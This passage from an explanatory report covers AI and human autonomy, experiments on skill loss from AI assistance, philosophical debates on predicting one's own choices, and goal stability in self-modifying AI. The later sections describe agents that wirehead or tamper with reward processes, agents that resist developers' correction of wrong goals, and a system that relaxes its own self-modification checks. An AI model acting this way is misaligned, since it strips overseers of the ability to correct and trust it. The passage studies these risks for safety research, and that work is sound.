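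Calvo and colleagues count this as a likely violation of autonomy. But they also recommend the questionnaires of self-determination theory, which measure how autonomous people feel. This viewer could score highly on them, and so could the residents of the well-run moral zoo in Price and Vold's essay. Researchers could learn more by telling viewers how YouTube had chosen their videos and then asking whether they still endorsed what they had watched.

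### Evidence on lost skills

Researchers have since tested the prediction that people who rely on AI lose skills. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, which they could ask for the answers, while a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

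| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the assistant could help weak participants reach that threshold. In the second experiment they used a pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

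How people used the assistant seems to affect how well they later solved problems alone. In the second experiment, participants who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

By the definition of an extender, these people lost more than the whole benefit when the assistant disappeared, at least for a few minutes. Their situation was still very different from Helen's. The sessions took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect would last. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people who skipped a problem may have seen no reason to try it.

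Evidence from longer use is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The review also includes a study that found no later loss of skill, and a school mathematics experiment in which an AI tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused.

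In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The researchers also found that people were faster with AI than they would be alone, so anyone who judged their ability by their assisted results would tend to overestimate it.

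These studies measure skill, and someone can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Many people have willingly let their long division get rusty. But they can endorse the loss only if they know about it. In a 2025 paper on AI that advises skilled professionals, Buijsman argues that their autonomy can erode when they have no reliable sign that the system is wrong, or when their values shift without their noticing. A doctor who knows that her detection rate falls without AI can choose to do some examinations unaided to stay in practice, but if her hospital measures only her rate with AI, she has no reason to think she needs the practice.

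## Whether a self-improving AI would keep its goals

The project's remaining strand concerned machines that could rewrite their own software. Engineers might align such a machine with human values and test it thoroughly, but their tests would cover only the current version. If each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of leaving the machine's goals intact, the chance that the goals would still be intact after 100 rewrites would be about 37%.

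An AI might also rewrite the checks on how it modifies itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a system that relaxes the standard a new version has to meet. Engineers would then have to recheck all their old guarantees.

There is also a reason for optimism. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. For the same reason, someone who badly wants to finish writing a novel would refuse a pill that removed that wish.

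Omohundro's argument works only if the system can predict how it would behave after a change. This raises the puzzle about self-prediction that the Centre connected with this strand. Price had been writing about the puzzle since at least 2007, and wrote two papers on it with Yang Liu, another Cambridge philosopher.

### Predicting a choice while making it

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Some philosophers think that while someone is deciding between red and white wine, she cannot have a credence of, say, 70% that she will choose the red, or at least cannot rationally have one. Their slogan, from Isaac Levi, is that "deliberation crowds out prediction". They allow that her friends can have credences about her choice, and that she can have them about what she will drink next week.

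Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The drinker is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. She also has better evidence than her friends, because she can notice her own slight inclination towards the red.

Hájek adds that gaps in a deliberating agent's credences would spread. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will worry. His credences would also vanish when he started deliberating and reappear when he stopped, whereas on the standard Bayesian view credences change only in response to evidence.

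Price, one of those Hájek criticizes, had argued that a deciding agent's authority over her own action overrides any prediction of it. Hájek thinks this is backwards, because if the agent has special authority about what she will do, her friends are the ones who should hesitate to assign it a probability.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps in credence are common and mostly harmless. Their title plays on Hájek's acronym for the thesis, DARC. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is still working out what it means. Saying she is still 75% sure would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. If she thinks a guilty butler would kill again, her credence about another murder is unsettled too, like Hájek's about his wife. Deciding what to do is also a way of updating one's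 beliefs, so a similar gap while deciding is unsurprising.

This deals with much of Hájek's complaint about gaps, but it is a weak defence of the thesis. Marple's gap exists because thinking takes time, and a fast enough computer would hardly have one.

Liu and Price therefore offer a second reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran, which does not depend on speed. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather, not your own mind. In the same way, someone who asks herself "What am I going to do?" normally answers by considering what to do. She comes to know what she will do by deciding. If the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast, and also whether you expect to order toast today, the second question just repeats the first while you are still making up your mind.

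Your phone might be able to predict your order. Liu and Price answer that the phone takes no responsibility for the choice, so on Moran's view it is not part of the agent who chooses. They accept that if you and the phone count as one extended agent, the thesis fails for that agent. Vold's work on extended minds makes this exception matter, since an AI extender could be such a phone.

Liu and Price defend a narrower thesis than the one Hájek attacks. They let the drinker keep a record of her earlier credence, as long as it no longer functions as a credence usually does, and Hájek could reasonably still call that record a credence. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), another reply to Hájek, makes the related complaint that his paper misses the most plausible version of the view.

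### A bet on one's own choice

Philosophers often use bets to measure credences, or degrees of belief. If a ticket pays £1 when it rains, someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay up to 70p for it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why this method fails when people bet on what they are still deciding. They use the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined degrees of belief by the bets people would accept.

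A small example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A woman prefers coffee to tea by £0.20. Someone offers her a ticket, at price *p*, that pays £1 if she chooses tea. Counting tea without a ticket as worth nothing, her four possible results in pounds are:

| | She chooses coffee | She chooses tea |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket | 0.20 − *p* | 1 − *p* |
| She does not buy it | 0.20 | 0 |

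Without the ticket, her best choice is coffee, worth £0.20. With it, her best choice is tea, worth £1 − *p*. She gains by buying the ticket if £1 − *p* is more than £0.20, so she will pay any price below £0.80.

She would do this even if, before the offer, she had been almost certain that she would have coffee. So her price does not mean she was 80% confident beforehand that she would choose tea. A ticket that paid £1 for choosing coffee, offered on its own, would be worth up to £1 to her, because she wants coffee anyway. If the two prices were credences, they would add up to 180%.

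Hájek accepts that bets fail here, but he thinks the problem is with the bets. He is confident every night that he will fall asleep. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Betting can change the credence it is supposed to measure, so the drop doesn't show that he had no credence before the bet.

Liu and Price largely agree. They claim that Ramsey's theory has no room for credences about a present choice, and they say it is easy to build other theories that allow them. The philosopher James Joyce has one in which an intention involves a belief that makes itself true. As tea starts to look better, the woman becomes more confident that she will decide on tea, and this confidence is part of how she decides.

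Joyce presents himself as an opponent of the crowding-out thesis. But he also says that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that his disagreement with Ramsey is mostly about which mental states to call beliefs. This seems right about the two theories, though it makes the dispute less important than either side supposed.

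### An AI that decides whether to change

The betting example also applies to machines that rewrite themselves, though neither paper discusses them. Suppose engineers offer an AI a reward for correctly forecasting whether it will change its goals today. If the AI controls the outcome, the reward may give it a reason to bring about whatever it forecast. Similarly, an AI's assurance that it will keep its goals is more like a statement of intention than an independent prediction. Others can rely on it only to the extent that the AI is honest and can control its later versions.

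The price in a bet could still be useful to engineers, even though it is not a probability. The tea drinker's price shows how strongly she prefers coffee, and an AI's price might show how much it would take to make the AI give up a goal.

The thesis allows others to predict what the AI will do, and allows the AI to predict what its later versions will do. Ramsey noted that a person can wonder "Shall I be able to keep it up?" by treating a future self as someone separate. An AI considering an update is in this position, because it chooses the update now and must forecast what the updated system will choose. So the puzzle is less of an obstacle to goal stability than CFI's description suggests. Whether the AI would want to keep its goals, and whether its forecasts would be accurate, remain open questions.

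### When an agent would keep its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their agent has a utility function, which gives what happens at each step a score from 0 to 1, and a policy, its rule for choosing actions. At each step it acts on the world and can also replace its utility function or policy. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the score for the next step plus the discounted value of all later steps.

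Two details of that calculation decide whether the agent keeps its goals. One is whether it scores the future by its present goals or by the goals it will have then. The other is whether it expects its present policy or its new one to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
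|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either policy | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its new policy | Avoids harmful changes |

They illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then receive a utility of 1 at every step. If it discounts each step by a factor *γ*, its total is 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), the highest possible. The ignorant agent might type the command by accident, because it does not see that doing so would affect its play. The realistic agent sees that it would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present goals, so it does not type the command.

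Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goals, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by those original goals. The proof covers only situations the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and that changing itself does not affect its beliefs about the world or how its goals score events. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement, so their agent can make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

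The agent in this model avoids the philosophers' puzzle because it needs no probability that it will take a particular action now. It has beliefs about how the world would respond to each action it could take, and it works out its later actions from the policy it would then have. It treats present and future choices differently, as Ramsey thought an agent should.

The theorem is less reassuring about safety. Stable goals help only if they are the right ones or people can still change them. Even if the realistic agent kept its goals, it could tamper with the chess program so that it seemed to be winning. If its designers had given it the wrong goals, it would resist their attempts to correct them. An agent meant to learn human values over time might even make itself stop learning, to protect the values it had so far.

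Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes goals that accept correction. The AI rates each action by the reward it would expect if it could block all updates without penalty, and looks no further ahead than that action. Because the rating already assumes that updates are blocked, the AI gains nothing by blocking them. Hudson shows that such goals also discourage deliberate self-modification. In experiments, they produced correctable behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted with them. Goals that accept correction look more useful than goals that are only stable, since designers are unlikely to get an AI's goals right the first time.

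### When an AI cannot trust its successor

Modern AI systems learn their goals in training, and nobody can determine those goals by inspecting the finished system. An AI that trained a better version of itself would therefore have trouble knowing the new version's goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this gives capable AIs a strong reason not to improve themselves. Salib's first version of the paper dates from May 2023.

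Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that gets rewards for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting. It is better at making paper clips, but the first AI wanted to bend metal, and now has a powerful rival for the metal.

Something like this mistake happens in practice. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with more keys than it needed, it kept collecting keys before opening the last chest. Making exact copies of itself might not help an AI either. If its goal is to bend metal itself, each copy will have the goal of doing the bending itself.

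Salib thinks that whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger, and aligning its successor. Salib expects it to see the danger first and solve alignment last, so it would hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment. AI progress would then plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

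That condition matters because companies decide when to train new models. The argument also assumes an AI that judges the future by its present goals, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. A hedonistic agent would have no such reason to avoid improving itself. Salib may be right that self-improvement is less likely than people assume, but an AI that refused to improve itself in order to protect its goals would have the same reason to resist retraining by its developers.

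There is now a little evidence from real systems. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tried them in test conversations and decided when to stop. In some of the 54 runs the models had no assigned goal, and in others their task was to become happier or better.

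The two Claude models chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run by hand to 101 versions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, even after more than 100 changes.

This result is encouraging but is a weak test of goal stability. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The models also could not alter their trained parameters, so any values they had learned in training could still shape each new prompt. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites another study in which alignment did shift over a limited series of updates. The paper treats the proofs about idealised agents as conditional results, and what happens over longer series as an open question.

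### The decision theory workshops

Liu and Price's two papers belong to a separate but related line of research. Liu and Price acknowledge a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation in both papers and don't mention "Agents and Persons" in either. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists Liu, a senior research fellow there, under another heading, "Decision Theory and AI". The papers are connected to the project through Price, who worked on both, and through their subject, which matches the project's goal stability strand.

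Liu and Price presented "Heart of DARCness" in Cambridge on 17 March, at a workshop on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped fund the workshop, does not give the year. It was probably 2016 or 2017, since Hájek had spoken in May 2015 at a Cambridge conference that Price co-organised, and their paper, which thanks a Cambridge audience for hearing an earlier version, was out by 2018. If the talk was in 2016, it came before CFI opened.

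A larger series, "Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence", began in 2017. According to its website, DECISION-AI, the series grew out of a Templeton-funded project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That centre and CFI ran it with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy at LMU Munich.

Liu, Price and Stephan Hartmann of LMU organised the first meeting, at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 31 July 2017. According to the programme, in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ramana Kumar's talk separated two tasks for decision theorists, finding the rules of good reasoning about means and ends and working out which decision procedures to install in AIs. Kumar thought the two leading decision theories were clearly poor answers to the second. David Danks spoke about a tension in making machines more autonomous. People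 specify less of what such a machine should do, but its benefits depend on their specifying the right things. Ulrike Hahn examined reasons to think decision theory might have little relevance to AI's future.

The second meeting was in Munich on 27 and 28 July 2018, with Reuben Stern of LMU as a fourth organiser. The programme (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2018) has Everitt, by then at Google DeepMind, speaking on "Goal Alignment in Reinforcement Learning", and List on how to represent moral judgements. Wolfgang Spohn, an early defender of the crowding-out thesis, also spoke, but on game theory.

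A third meeting followed in Canberra in 2019, with the Australian National University's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. A fourth was planned for Beijing in 2020, but Covid prevented it, as Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) explain in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*. They wrote it for a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, which combined papers from the meetings with others from an open call.

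In an abstract in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021), Everitt, Kumar and two others take up a problem that the 2016 theorem did not cover. They study when an AI that learns from rewards would have a reason to tamper with the reward process, either by changing how the system calculates rewards or by corrupting the information that goes into the calculation. They describe design principles that together can remove the reason for both kinds of tampering. In another paper, Caspar Oesterheld shows that the behaviour of an AI that tries to please an overseer can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as the AI's own.

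The strategic partnership between Cambridge and LMU Munich funded a further joint project from 2020 to 2024. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists Hartmann and Jacob Stegenga, of Cambridge, as the project's team. The project's questions included how to train machines to make rational decisions and how to make those decisions understandable to people.
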